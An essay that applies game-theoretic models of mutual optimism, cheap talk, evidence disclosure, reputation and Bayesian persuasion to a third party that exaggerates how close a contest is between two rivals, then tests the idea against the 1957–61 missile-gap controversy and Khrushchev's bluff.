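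A war that A wins is usually bad for the third party. It removes one of the two rivals seeking its support and leaves A with no rival to fear and a good idea of who misled it. The third party would therefore normally prefer that A alone or both rivals believe the lie, rather than B alone. A third party that earns money from the fighting might not share this preference.

### Can two rational rivals both prefer to fight?

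The war in the table happens because each side expects more from fighting than the other will concede. The historian Geoffrey Blainey made the best-known argument that wars start from conflicting estimates of relative power, which political scientists call *mutual optimism*. Fey and Ramsay point out in *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007) that the two sides' estimates only have to be inconsistent with each other, so they don't both have to think they will probably win. A's 98% and B's 31% are inconsistent because they add up to 129%.

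The political scientists Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay doubted that rational rivals could stay in this position. They began with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree, they bet on who rolled higher, and each also pays a small fee. Suppose each is willing to bet with a 4, 5 or 6. Alice's 4 can then only tie or lose, because Bob agrees to bet only if he has at least a 4. The same is true of Bob's 4, so both should stop betting on 4s. Once they do, a 5 can only tie or lose as well. That leaves only 6s, and since two 6s always tie and both players would still pay the fee, neither should ever agree to bet.

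Fey and Ramsay proved a similar result for war. Private information alone never leads rational rivals to fight if war occurs only when both sides stand firm, either side can always choose a settlement instead, and both know that war is wasteful. Each should see the other's willingness to fight as evidence that it has overrated itself or underrated its opponent. They extended the result to leaders who mishandle information in certain ways, including taking it at face value.

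B could use this reasoning against the third party. If A's strength were 44, it should accept anything above 59, so when A turns down 79, B ought to wonder whether A is stronger than 44. But B also knows that A can't see B's strength. A might be refusing because it wrongly thinks B's strength is 25, or it might be weak and holding out for better terms. How far B revises its estimate depends on whether it trusts A's judgement more than the third party's word. The dice game has no third party, but suppose a bystander told Bob that Alice had rolled a 2. If Bob trusted him, a 3 would look like an excellent number to bet on, and Alice's eagerness to bet would have to outweigh the bystander's report as well as Bob's own hopes to change his mind.

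Slantchev and Tarar objected that the proof's conditions let either side choose a settlement, and so impose peace on an opponent who would rather fight. If A expects 88 from a war, B can't make it accept 79. In the single-offer model they prefer, war happens if and only if both sides are optimistic. They still think both sides bring about war in that model, because the side making the offer could have secured peace with a generous one.

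In reply, Fey and Ramsay (2011) pointed out in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* that only one side in this model has private information and that "optimistic" means something different for each side. The informed side is optimistic if it is likely to do well in a war, while the other is optimistic if it thinks its low offer will be accepted. If the second side has even a tiny amount of private information, optimism and war no longer match exactly. They compared the question to shared offices where any occupant can switch on the light. The light is often on when two people are in, but it is also on when only one is, so double occupancy doesn't explain it.

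*Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory* (Fey and Ramsay 2019) gives an example in which two optimistic rivals stay at peace, while war breaks out when only one side is optimistic. Each of two countries has poison gas, gas masks or neither, and knows only its own case. Either can attack, and if neither does, they divide the prize equally. A country with gas has a 90% chance of beating one with neither, but only a 30% chance of beating one with masks. All other pairings are even. Averaged over the three possible opponents, a country with masks has a 57% chance of winning, so war seems better than half the prize if it would do little damage. But all of that advantage comes from facing an opponent with gas, which will attack anyway. The country's own decision matters only against opponents that would otherwise keep the peace, and it should settle with them because its chance of beating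 them is only 50%. Two countries with masks therefore remain at peace although both are optimistic, while a country with gas attacks one with neither, even though the victim never expected to do well.

They also proved that if two rivals are both optimistic but would have kept the peace, giving complete information to only one of them leads to war. A third party can therefore start a war by briefing one side, even if the briefing is entirely honest. In the case of the two masked countries, the informed one learns that its chance of winning is only 50% and doesn't want to fight. The other still expects 57%. It used to discount this figure because the opponents it could beat would have attacked it first, but a fully informed opponent with gas wouldn't attack a country with masks. It no longer has a reason to discount the figure, so it attacks.

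The disagreement is partly about which word belongs in the explanation. But Fey and Ramsay accept that where either side can start a war, the possibility that even one side is too optimistic creates some risk of war. In the running example, B's mistake is enough to create that risk, even though A sees the situation correctly.

Mistakes about strength are also harder to deal with than mistakes about how much a rival minds fighting. Fey and Ramsay, in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (2011), studied all possible bargaining procedures that leave each side free to walk away. When rivals are unsure only about how much the other minds fighting, some procedures avoid war completely. When they are unsure about strength and neither minds fighting much, every procedure carries some risk of war, because news about A's strength changes what B should expect from a war, while news about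 how much A minds fighting doesn't. Fey and Ramsay found that an outsider could restore peace by subsidising the settlement. A swing player usually takes money from the rivals, so it would have to give up that income to do this.

### How quickly fighting corrects the mistake

If B goes to war because it thinks that A has 44, it should learn from the fighting that A is stronger than that. But this could take a surprisingly long time, because B already expected to be the weaker side and isn't shocked when it loses. Suppose that B starts out 90% sure of the third party's report, and that each battle has the odds given above for the whole war. An A with 60 would win 98% of battles and an A with 44 would win 69%. After one defeat, B is still 86% sure. It has to lose seven battles in a row before it thinks the report is more likely false than true. This probably overstates how slowly an army would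 learn, since B can also count its losses and see what A brings to the field. B would detect a more extreme lie sooner. If the third party had told B that it was the stronger side, the first few defeats would have been much harder to explain.

The rivals can also learn from each other's offers, perhaps more quickly. In Fearon and Jin's model, a government makes offers to a rebel group while they fight, and only the rebels know their costs, their strength or both. When only the costs are private, the length of the war shrinks toward zero as the government makes offers more frequently. The rebels know the government can't stop itself from improving an offer they refuse, so it soon has to offer what the toughest rebels would accept.

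When a government doesn't know how strong the rebels are, a war can last for years under reasonable assumptions. Rebels who accept a generous offer may be showing that they were weak and that the government offered more than it needed to, so the government becomes reluctant to raise its offers. In a version of the model where neither side can bind itself to a deal it would regret, the government may start with serious offers and then make only offers that everyone knows the rebels will refuse. Once the fighting has revealed enough about the rebels' strength, the government suddenly makes an offer they are certain to accept. Fearon and Jin think this fits the record of real wars, where the sides often fight for long periods with incompatible aims and then turn abruptly to serious talks. A rival that knows it is losing may still refuse to concede anything, for fear that a concession would reveal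 its weakness and lead the other side to ask for more.

In the model, if weak and strong rebels are equally likely to survive another month of fighting, the government can learn which kind it faces only from how they respond to offers. If strong rebels are more likely to survive, each month the rebels last also raises the government's estimate of their strength. In Robert Powell's 2004 model, the closest earlier one, the sides also learned from both offers and battles. Powell found that uncertainty about strength might require at least one battle before a settlement, but he did not examine how much fighting there would be if offers came quickly.

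Not everyone accepts that false beliefs can sustain long wars. Powell himself later argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that explanations based on information often account poorly for prolonged conflict and give an odd reading of some historical cases. He put more weight on rivals' inability to commit to keeping an agreement as their power changes. Nearly every crisis also involves uncertainty, yet few end in war. Fearon and Jin's results partly answer the objection about long wars, but only if the uncertainty is about strength and the sides can't reveal their strength in a less destructive way.

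If B learned slowly, it would value the third party's help for longer. At the start of the war, B thinks a further 8 would raise its chance from 31% to 69%. After several defeats, it may want an ally more than before and not yet have concluded that the third party lied.

### When the third party takes sides

In the models so far, the third party stays out of the fighting once it starts. Powell's *Taking Sides in Wars of Attrition* (2017) adds a third actor to a war in which two sides, each unsure about the other, fight until one gives up. The third party cares who wins and wants to be on the winning side if it joins. It also gains or loses while the war continues.

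These motives conflict for a dishonest swing player. It knows the true gap is 20, so if it wants to finish on the winning side, it should favour A, however much B is willing to pay. But if it makes money while the war lasts, for example by selling weapons or information, it may prefer to join neither side and let B keep believing it can win. Powell found an effect in the model that tends to make the third party's choice of side unpredictable and coalitions unstable over time, so a rival that has paid for support may lose it later in the war.

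Intervening can also do harm when the third party wants to help its ally. *Third-Party Intervention in Conflicts and the Indirect Samaritan's Dilemma* (Amegashie, 2009) models a third party that knows everything relevant about its ally but not about the ally's enemy. In some of the model's equilibria, the intervention makes matters worse. This third party could do harm because of what it doesn't know, whereas the swing player in the running example knows both rivals' strengths and would do harm through what it tells them.

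Three-sided disputes may end in war even when nobody has lied and everybody's estimates are right. Two rivals with correct beliefs always have some deal that both prefer to fighting, but Gallop found that such a deal is not guaranteed when there are more than two players. One plausible reason is that when two players reach an agreement, the third can offer one of them something better. If A and B fail to settle while a swing player is talking to both of them, it could be because they believe false reports about each other, or because the swing player openly keeps making better offers.

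## When rivals would believe a report that the contest is close

A swing player has a reason to call every contest close, so a rival who understands this should ignore the claim. The swing player can get more for its support by exaggerating how close the contest is only if it has some way to make the rivals believe the claim.

Suppose the gap is either 4, which makes the contest close, or 20, which makes it lopsided. The third party knows which it is. A doesn't, and thinks there is a 30% chance that the contest is close. The third party's support is worth up to 61 to A in a close contest and 8 in a lopsided one, so with no report at all A will pay up to 0.3 × 61 + 0.7 × 8 = 23.9. More generally, if A puts the chance of a close contest at *q*,

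A's highest price = 8 + 53*q*.

A would pay 61 if it took the word "close" at face value, but if it knows the third party always says "close", it still thinks the chance is 30% and pays 23.9.

### What talk alone can convey

Cheap talk can be informative when the speaker and the listener want similar things. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed adviser whose interests differ somewhat from the listener's. The adviser can't credibly give an exact figure, because the listener would suspect exaggeration, but can credibly name a range that contains the truth. In a standard version of the model, the truth is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the adviser wants the listener to act as if it were 0.05 higher than it is. The adviser can then distinguish at most three ranges, roughly 0 to 0.13, 0.13 to 0.47 and 0.47 to 1.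 The top range is the widest because an adviser who wants to raise the listener's estimate is least believable when reporting a high number. An adviser who wants to raise it by 0.25 or more can't convey any information.

A slightly over-cautious military attaché might fit this model, but a swing player doesn't, because it wants A to think the contest is close whether or not it is. Lipnowski and Ravid (2020) studied speakers of this kind in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, such as salespeople on commission and politicians who want to win elections. Such a speaker would always send the message that earned it the most, so every message it actually uses must earn it the same amount. A pays more when it thinks a close contest is more likely, so two messages can bring in the same payment only if they leave A with the same belief. A therefore learns nothing from what the swing player says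 about the gap.

Some speakers with obvious motives can still gain by talking. Lipnowski and Ravid proved that a speaker can do better than silence only if there is some way of releasing information in which every message leaves the speaker better off than silence would. In their example, a think tank advises a lawmaker on two reforms, and only one of them is good. The think tank prefers the second reform to the first, but prefers either to no reform. A lawmaker who can't tell which one is good will pass neither. If the think tank always named the good reform, the lawmaker would pass it, so the think tank would be better off than if it had stayed silent, whichever reform it named.

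The think tank would then be tempted to name the second reform every time. It can stay believable by recommending its favourite whenever that reform is good and also a third of the time when it is bad. The lawmaker is then only 75% sure that the recommended reform is good, which is just low enough to make her indifferent between passing it and not. She passes it half the time. The think tank now gains no more by naming its favourite than by naming the other, so it has no reason to cheat.

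A swing player fails Lipnowski and Ravid's test because it earns 8 by reporting "lopsided" and 23.9 by staying silent. It might pass if it also had something to sell in a lopsided contest. Suppose A would pay for troops if it knew the contest was close, and for a short route through the swing player's territory if it knew B was weak, but would buy neither while unsure. The swing player would then profit from either report, and A could believe both. A rival deciding how far to trust a supplier of intelligence should therefore ask what the supplier would have earned by reporting the opposite.

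Comparisons are also easier to believe than claims about how close the contest is. In another of Lipnowski and Ravid's examples, a seller with several products doesn't mind which one the buyer chooses, so the seller can credibly say which is best. A third party could similarly tell A which of two fronts needs its help. If the help is worth 61 on one front and 8 on the other, and A doesn't know which is which, A will pay up to 34.5 for help on a front chosen at random and up to 61 once it knows. The third party earns 61 whichever front it names, so it has no reason to lie.

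Chung and Harbaugh tested a similar recommendation game in experiments, and people behaved largely as the theory predicts. Experts whose interests were balanced enough persuaded their listeners. When listeners knew that an expert favoured one option, they partly discounted a recommendation for it. Discounting it only partly wasn't necessarily gullible, because even a biased expert's recommendation can carry some information in this game.

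### Evidence that the third party can't forge

Frechette (2017) sorts models of communication by whether the listener can verify a message and whether the sender can commit in advance to a rule for choosing it. Cheap talk has neither feature. If a third party has satellite photographs of B's bases, the rivals can at least verify its message, so the objection that it would say "close" anyway is much weaker. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom began the study of such cases in 1981. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes their approach as one in which the sender can withhold information but can't lie.

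Suppose the gap is equally likely to be 4, 8, 12, 16 or 20, and A knows that the third party has proof of the true figure. The third party's support is worth 61, 46, 29, 16 or 8 to A at those gaps, respectively. If the third party never showed its proof, A would pay the average, 32. A third party with proof of a gap of 4 or 8 would do better to show it. Once A expects this, A can infer from silence that the gap is at least 12, and the price after silence falls to about 18. A third party with proof of a gap of 12 would now show it too, which cuts the price after silence to 12, and then one with proof of 16 would do the same. Only a gap of 20 is left, so A should treat silence as a sign that the contest is lopsided.

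This reasoning fails if A isn't sure that the third party has any proof. Suppose there are again two possible gaps, but the third party has proof only half the time. It shows proof of a close contest and hides proof of a lopsided one. Silence might now mean only that it has no proof, so A lowers its estimate of the chance of a close contest from 30% to 18%, instead of to zero, and pays up to 17 instead of 8. A supplier hiding proof of a lopsided contest therefore gains if nobody knows what it collects. A rival who knew which sites the supplier had photographed could learn much more from a missing photograph.

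Genuine evidence can also mislead. Joel Sobel's *Lying and Deception in Games* separates lying, which depends on the accepted meaning of a message, from deception, which depends on how the audience interprets it. A swing player that always tells A the contest is close, when A ignores these reports, tells many lies without deceiving A. If it shows A real photographs of B's best regiment and leaves out the regiments that can't fight, it may deceive A without saying anything false.

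A can also ask why B hasn't produced the same evidence. If B really had 56, it would often gain by proving it, unless it hoped to surprise A in a war. A should therefore be wary of a third party that offers to prove something B could easily have proved itself.

### Reputation

When the third party has no proof, A can judge the report by the third party's record. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models people who must decide whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain. A person becomes credible by consistently providing accurate and valuable information, and may later benefit from exploiting that trust.

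Suppose A thinks there is an 80% chance that the third party is honest and always reports the truth, and a 20% chance that it is dishonest and always says "close". A will hear "close" in all of the 30% of contests that are close and in a fifth of the 70% that are lopsided. That adds up to 44% of contests. After hearing "close", A should put the chance of a close contest at 0.30/0.44, or 68%, and pay up to 44.

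The same report lowers A's trust in the third party. An honest third party says "close" 30% of the time and a dishonest one always does, so the chance that this one is honest falls to 0.8 × 0.30/0.44, or 55%. If A faces a new contest with the same odds and hears "close" again, it will pay only 34, and its trust will fall to 26%, then to 10% after a third such report.

The third party gains little even if A later finds out that a contest really was close. An honest third party and a dishonest one would both have reported that, so A's trust just returns to 80%. Only a report against the third party's own interest can raise that trust further. If the third party says "lopsided", A will pay only 8, but A also learns that the third party is honest, since in this example a dishonest one never says that.

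A more patient dishonest supplier could take advantage of this. In two consecutive lopsided contests with equal prizes, a supplier that says "close" both times can collect 44 + 34 = 78 if A never learns the true gaps, while one that says "lopsided" and then "close" can collect 8 + 61 = 69. Telling the truth first collects more only if the second prize is over about a third larger than the first. If A always learns the truth after each contest, A doesn't believe the second report of a supplier that lied in the first. That supplier collects 44 + 24 = 68, so telling the truth first is slightly better even when the prizes are equal.

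These calculations assume that A takes a report of "lopsided" as proof of honesty, but A shouldn't if dishonest suppliers plan ahead. If they all told the truth about small contests, their records would look the same as those of honest suppliers. A long run of accurate reports on minor matters is therefore weak evidence that a supplier is honest about something much bigger. A should look for past reports against interest in which the supplier gave up about as much as it stands to gain now.

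Concern for reputation can distort what an honest supplier says too. Each time it truthfully reports a close contest that A can't check, it loses some of A's trust. To protect future business, it might start describing close contests as lopsided, and then A could no longer rely on reports of a lopsided contest either.

### Committing to a rule in advance

The third party might also commit to a reporting rule before it learns the gap. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) worked out how much a sender can gain this way when the listener is rational and knows the rule. In their main example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict a defendant who has a 30% chance of being guilty. The judge will convict if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses which investigation to run but must report the result honestly.

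An investigation that always found the truth would lead to a conviction 30% of the time. The prosecutor does better with one that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of the innocent ones. The judge then sees evidence of guilt in 60% of cases and convicts in all of them, though half of those defendants are innocent. Convicting is still reasonable, even though the judge knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

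A swing player with a fixed price can use the same rule. If the price is 34.5, halfway between 8 and 61, A will buy only if it thinks the contest is at least 50% likely to be close. A never buys without a report, and it buys in 30% of contests when reports are honest. If the third party commits to saying "close" in every close contest and in 3/7 of lopsided ones, A hears "close" in 60% of contests, puts the chance of a close contest at exactly 50%, and buys. Compared with honest reporting, this doubles sales and raises the third party's average income from about 10 to about 21, while A's average gain per purchase falls from 26.5 to zero.

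The advantage disappears if the price follows A's belief. Under the 3/7 rule, A pays 34.5 after "close" and 8 after "lopsided", an average of 23.9 (0.6 × 34.5 + 0.4 × 8). With honest reports, A pays 61 in 30% of contests and 8 in the other 70%, which also averages 23.9.

| Average income of the third party | Price follows A's belief | Price fixed at 34.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Says nothing, or talks without commitment or proof | 23.9 | 0 |
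| Always tells the truth, and A knows it | 23.9 | 10.4 |
| Commits to the 3/7 rule | 23.9 | 20.7 |
| Always says "close" to an A that believes it | 61 | 34.5 |

Every other rule also gives 23.9. A rational listener's beliefs must average out to its starting belief, so if a message raises its estimate in some cases, its estimate must fall in others. A's price rises by the same amount for each extra percentage point of belief, so its average payment can't change. Kamenica and Gentzkow showed that whether a sender gains depends on how its payoff curves with the listener's belief, and when the relationship is a straight line, as it is here, the sender gains nothing. They also proved that no other form of communication can earn a sender more than full commitment does, so no sender can talk a rational A into paying more than 23.9 on average.

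The earlier examples follow the same pattern. The supplier that has proof half the time collects 61 when it shows proof and 17 when it stays silent, for an average of 23.9. In the reputation example, a dishonest supplier collects 44 in every contest and an honest one averages 19, and the average across both kinds is again 23.9. A overpays the liars and makes up for it by underpaying the honest suppliers it can't tell apart from them. Honest suppliers therefore have a financial reason to want their reports checked.

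Commitment of this kind is realistic in some settings. Kamenica and Gentzkow mention that American prosecutors must disclose evidence that favours the accused, that medical journals require researchers to register a trial before enrolling anyone, and that schools and rating agencies can commit to a scoring procedure. An intelligence service that keeps its methods secret can't easily commit in this way. A commercial supplier that published its method and let outsiders audit it might come closer.

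A commitment is less useful when the rivals only half believe it. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* gives the example of a central bank whose messages persuade a firm less when the bank is weak, because the firm no longer takes them at face value. Suppose there is a one-in-three chance that the third party will ignore its rule and say "close" regardless, and that A can't tell when it does. Under the 3/7 rule, A then sees only a 41% chance that the contest is close after hearing "close", and won't buy at a fixed price of 34.5. The third party can still persuade A to buy by adopting a stricter rule, under which it calls only 1/7 of lopsided contests close. If the chance that it ignores the rule is above 3/7, no rule will persuade A to buy at that price.

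### How a careful rival can still lose

A's protection depends partly on terms that can adjust to its belief, and many terms can't. The third party may want something indivisible, such as a naval base or a seat in the cabinet, or an earlier contract may have fixed the terms. Offers between the rivals can also jump at a threshold. In the single-offer model used earlier, A offers B 21 if it thinks the chance that B has 56 is above about 51%, and otherwise offers nothing. If A initially puts that chance at 30%, a reporting rule slightly more honest than the 3/7 rule would get B the offer in about 59% of contests instead of 30%, and B might be willing to share the proceeds with the third party.

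A also has to start with an accurate estimate of how often such contests are close. If 30% of them are close but A thinks half are, then without a report A will pay 34.5 for support worth 23.9 on average. The third party then does best to keep quiet, since honest reports would lower its average income to 23.9.

Some rivals may plan around a single best estimate of the gap instead of weighing up the possibilities. A third party facing this kind of rival earns more by reporting the gap honestly than by keeping quiet. For example, with a 30% chance of a gap of 4 and a 70% chance of a gap of 20, the average is 15.2, and at that gap A would pay only 18. Honest reports would raise the third party's average income from 18 to 23.9.

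A supplier profits most from a rival that doesn't discount what it hears, as the last row of the table shows. Even a small misjudgement is expensive for the rival. If 20% of suppliers are dishonest but A thinks only 5% are, then when A hears "close" it will pay 55 for support worth 44 on average.

A rival that weighs reports carefully also protects only itself. In the same single-offer model, B makes a low offer when it thinks there is more than a 41% chance that A has 44 rather than 60. If B starts at 30%, it makes a generous offer and there is no war. If a supplier that B thinks is 80% likely to be honest then says the contest is close, B's estimate rises to 68% and it makes the low offer. If A has 60, it refuses and they fight, which happens in 14% of contests. B is right to listen, because its average result rises from 12 to about 18. But A can end up in a war because of a report it never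 saw and could not correct.

### Organisers who want a hard-fought contest

*Information Disclosure in Contests* (Zhang and Zhou, 2014) uses Kamenica and Gentzkow's method to study what a contest organiser should tell the contestants about each other. The organiser wants them to put in as much effort as possible, and commits to a reporting rule in advance. The share rule decides who wins, with effort in place of strength. Everyone knows how much A values the prize, but only B knows how much B values it.

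Contestants tend to try harder when they are well matched. According to Zhang and Zhou's formula, two contestants who both know that they each value the prize at 50 put in a total effort of 25. The total falls to 24 if they value it at 60 and 40, and to 9 if they value it at 90 and 10.

If B's valuation can only be high or low, the organiser should reveal either everything or nothing about it. Revealing everything is best when A's valuation is at least √(high × low), whatever the odds of each. If A's valuation is below both of B's possible valuations, the organiser would like to tell A when B's valuation is low, since they are then fairly well matched, and hide a high valuation that might discourage A. It can't do both, because A would infer from silence that B's valuation is high. Hiding B's valuation in both cases then produces more effort than revealing it.

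Clark and Kundu (2021), in *Partial Information Disclosure in a Contest*, pointed out that this result assumes that every type of contestant makes some effort. If B cares little about the prize, it may give up against a strong A, and the organiser may then do best with partial disclosure. In their example, A values the prize at 16, and B values it at 4 (strong) with a 30% chance and at 1 (weak) otherwise. Total effort averages 1.49 if the organiser says nothing and 1.62 if it always reveals B's type. It rises to 1.72, about 6% more than with full disclosure, if the organiser calls B strong whenever B is strong and also 2/7 of the time when B is weak. The false reports make a lopsided contest look closer than it is, and they raise total effort even though A knows the rule.

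*Information Design in Simultaneous All-Pay Auction Contests* (Kuang, Zhao and Zheng, 2018) studies contests in which each of two contestants privately knows how much it values the prize, the greater effort always wins and the loser's effort is wasted. A well-designed public message increases total effort for almost any starting odds. The organiser does best when the two valuations are correlated to the right degree, because each contestant then has reason to think that its opponent's valuation is similar to its own, and on average their efforts use up the whole value of the prize.

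This organiser says the same thing to both contestants. A swing player could do the same to avoid giving the rivals contradictory figures. If it announced publicly that they were evenly matched, A would conclude that B had nearly 60, and B would conclude that A had little more than 40. The rivals would find no contradiction if they compared what they had heard, and would discover the lie only by revealing their own strengths.

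A message can also mislead by grouping cases that have little in common. *Persuasion with Non-Linear Preferences* (Kolotilin, Corrao and Wolitzky, 2022) develops a more general theory that explains one of Zhang and Zhou's conditions. In its model, the sender never needs a message that covers more than two possible states of the world. Those two can be far apart, as when a regulator gives the weakest and strongest banks the same stress-test result. Similarly, a third party with many possible gaps between the rivals to report might use one message for some very close contests and some very lopsided ones, instead of giving a vague range.

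The contest organisers in these models all want effort from the rivals, which doesn't necessarily bring the organiser income. The findings apply most directly to a third party that earns money from the effort itself, such as an official who takes money from competing lobbyists or a company that sells weapons to both sides. Under the share rule, such a third party can gain from an even contest, while a swing player gains almost nothing by exaggerating closeness. The findings are much weaker evidence about a third party that charges for choosing a side.

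### Mediators and provocateurs

A mediator who only wants peace has much the same credibility problem as a swing player. Such a mediator would tell a rival that its opponent is determined to fight whether or not this was true, because the warning encourages concessions. The political scientist Andrew Kydd argued in *Which Side Are You On?* (2003) that, for this reason, a rival may find a mediator credible only if the mediator is biased in that rival's favour. A mediator who shares a rival's interests doesn't want that rival to concede too much, so it has a reason to warn of a tough opponent only when there is one.

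A swing player would need a very strong bias toward A to have no reason to lie. If A falsely believes the gap is 4, it loses about 14 in a settlement with B, and the most it will pay the third party rises from 8 to 61. The third party could gain 53 by lying, while A would lose 67 in total. Lying stops being worthwhile only if the third party cares about A's losses about 80% as much as about its own income. Few alliances are that close, and B would have good reason to distrust a third party so devoted to A.

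Talk can influence rivals even when the speaker openly wants conflict, as the economists Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström showed in *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (2012). In their model, two countries choose between aggressive and peaceful actions, and neither is sure how aggressive the other is inclined to be. An extremist who knows one country's inclinations makes a public statement. If each country becomes more aggressive when it expects aggression from the other, a hawkish extremist can provoke both.

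The other country takes the provocation seriously because the extremist has a reason to avoid making it. The extremist wants its own country to be aggressive and the other to stay peaceful, but the provocation makes the other more aggressive too. The extremist gains from it only when it will make its own country aggressive, so the other country has good reason to expect aggression. If each country instead backs down when it expects aggression, a hawkish extremist can't manipulate them this way.

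A swing player takes less risk by exaggerating to A than to B, because A's mistake leads to a worse settlement for A but not to a war. If B is misled, A will refuse B's terms because it knows the gap is really 20, and the third party could lose both customers in the resulting war. A third party that would lose more from a war than it could gain from the lie has a reason to tell B the truth, so B has a reason to believe it when it says that the gap is 4. It could still tell B that the gap was 7, which leaves room for a deal. A lacks even this limited protection, so it has a greater need for a second supplier with different interests.

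## Evidence from history and from experiments with people

In theory, a swing player can profit by exaggerating how close a contest is. A case shows that someone has actually done this only if it meets four conditions: the supplier of the information gained when the contest looked closer, the supplier knew the contest was more lopsided than they claimed, at least one rival believed the claim, and that rival gave up more as a result.

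The hardest things to prove are that a supplier knew its report was false and that a rival paid more because of it. A false report may be an honest mistake, so proving knowledge takes evidence of what the supplier thought in private. Proving that the report raised the payment takes an estimate of what the rival would have paid without it, which historians rarely have. Experimenters can get one by sending people different messages at random, but those people are usually donors or voters, who differ in many ways from a rival buying an ally.

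Stories about cunning go-betweens often confuse this tactic with two others. One is arming a rival. In the running example, the third party could give B weapons that raise its strength from 40 to 56. A would then pay up to 61 for the third party's support, as it would if it believed a lie about B's strength, but here its belief would be correct. An inspection of B's army would expose a lie but confirm a real increase in strength. However, the weapons cost something, and A may find out who supplied them.

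The third party could also try to stop A and B from uniting against it. Making them suspicious of each other's intentions would work just as well as misleading them about strength.

### The missile gap

Between 1957 and 1961, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was overtaking them in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could reach the United States from Soviet territory. In the JFK Library panel discussion *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, the journalist Fred Kaplan said that American officials expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred ICBMs by 1961, against perhaps a few dozen of their own, and feared that a surprise attack might leave the United States unable to strike back. The Soviet Union had four ICBMs in 1961.

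The armed services and the CIA disagreed about the numbers throughout. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) list what each had predicted a year earlier. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) contains the joint estimate that replaced those predictions in September 1961, along with the Air Force's dissent.

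| Who made the estimate, and when | Soviet ICBMs in 1961 | Soviet ICBMs in mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10 to 25 | 75 to 125 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | about 50 | about 250 |

The Air Force clearly gained from high numbers. Kaplan pointed out that more Soviet missiles and bombers meant the US needed more of its own, which meant a bigger budget for the Air Force. Democrats gained too, because they could accuse President Eisenhower of neglecting the country's defences.

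It is much less clear that the Air Force knew its prediction was too high. Its figure for 1961 was 50 times too high, but the CIA's was almost 40 times too high and the Army and Navy's more than 12 times. Self-interest might explain why the Air Force went higher than the CIA, but they shared most of the error. Part of that error came from the question the analysts were answering. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, they projected how many missiles the Soviet Union could deploy, and the Defense Department didn't begin to present how many the Soviets probably would deploy until January 1960. An analyst's worst-case figure can be honest and still mislead people when a senator quotes it.

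For a long time, the evidence also couldn't rule out the worst case. Day explains in *Of myths and missiles* that American spy planes couldn't photograph the whole Soviet Union, so Air Force analysts could always suppose that the missing missiles were in the parts nobody had seen. Satellites ruled this out only in late 1961. Kaplan recalled that Air Force intelligence officers kept showing slides of a medieval tower in Siberia for years, suggesting that there might be an ICBM inside. That looks like motivated reasoning, but people who reason this way often believe their conclusions. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, blamed the myth on "emotionally guided but nonetheless patriotic individuals in the Pentagon". Greg Thielmann, writing for the Arms Control Association, thinks it is difficult to reach firm conclusions about the Air Force's motives, and nothing in the estimates settles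 the question.

Many people believed the high numbers. The Air Force leaked its estimates, and the columnist Joseph Alsop and others used them to argue their case in the press. In 1960 Senator Stuart Symington asked CIA director Allen Dulles, who had refused to discuss the latest estimate, to divide 36 by 12. Dulles answered, and the *New York Times* reported that he had conceded a three-to-one Soviet lead. Eisenhower doubted the gap but couldn't explain why without revealing the spy planes. Day found that Dulles had briefed Kennedy on Soviet missiles in July 1960, so Kennedy had less excuse for ignorance than his admirers later suggested. But the CIA's own estimate was still far too high then, so he would not have learned from the briefing that the gap was imaginary.

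It is also unclear how much of the United States' spending on missiles resulted from its false belief in a missile gap. The country went on to build 1,000 ICBMs, but Kaplan writes that senior officials understood by about March 1961 that there was no gap, or that it favoured the United States. According to the historian Tim Naftali, when Kennedy asked McNamara why they still had to buy so many missiles, the answer was political, because nobody wanted to risk the Soviet Union starting a major programme that would put the United States behind four years later. The scare may have made a large force harder to refuse, but officials bought a good part of that force after they knew the gap wasn't real.

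The case also fits a seller of weapons better than a swing player. The Air Force belonged to one rival and couldn't have joined the other, and it warned that the United States would soon be far behind, not that the two were level. In the contest where the lead matters but luck plays some part, a rival that believes it is 20 behind would pay a swing player only 8, the same as if it knew it was 20 ahead. A swing player would therefore gain less by causing this much alarm than by making the rivals think they were level. Someone selling missiles can profit from either belief, as long as the customer thinks it can still catch up.

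A source's motive shows which way it is likely to lean, but not how far it is from the truth. The Army's and Navy's predictions were the lowest and the most accurate. Kaplan said that people didn't take them seriously, because neither service stood to get money from a race in long-range missiles and both competed with the Air Force for funds. The CIA's later, lower figures persuaded people partly because it had no missile budget to protect, but mainly because it had photographs. Even the CIA had something to gain, as the historian John Prados pointed out on the same panel, since it wanted to establish itself as an authority on military matters.

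### Khrushchev's bluff

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, certainly knew that his country was not ahead in missiles, but he boasted that his factories were turning them out like sausages. When his son asked why he exaggerated, he replied, as the Arms Control Association reports, that the number of missiles mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power. His government had already used a similar bluff at a 1955 air show, where Soviet pilots flew the same bombers round in a long loop so that the foreign officers watching would count them several times. By the time of the missile gap, Khrushchev also had a spy on the staff of the American Joint Chiefs, an Army colonel named William Whalen, who could see the American estimates, so Khrushchev could check how well the bluff was working.

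This case passes the tests of knowledge and belief more clearly than anything else in the history discussed here, but it comes from the weaker rival, not a third party. In the late 1950s, American newspaper readers would have read much the same story from Khrushchev and the Air Force, who both had reasons to want people to believe them.

It is doubtful that Khrushchev gained from the bluff. In late 1959 he had decided to spend less on conventional forces and more on consumer goods while his engineers worked on better missiles, and he needed to hide Soviet military weakness in the meantime. Naftali thinks the bluff encouraged the United States to build more weapons, which made the real balance worse for the Soviet Union.

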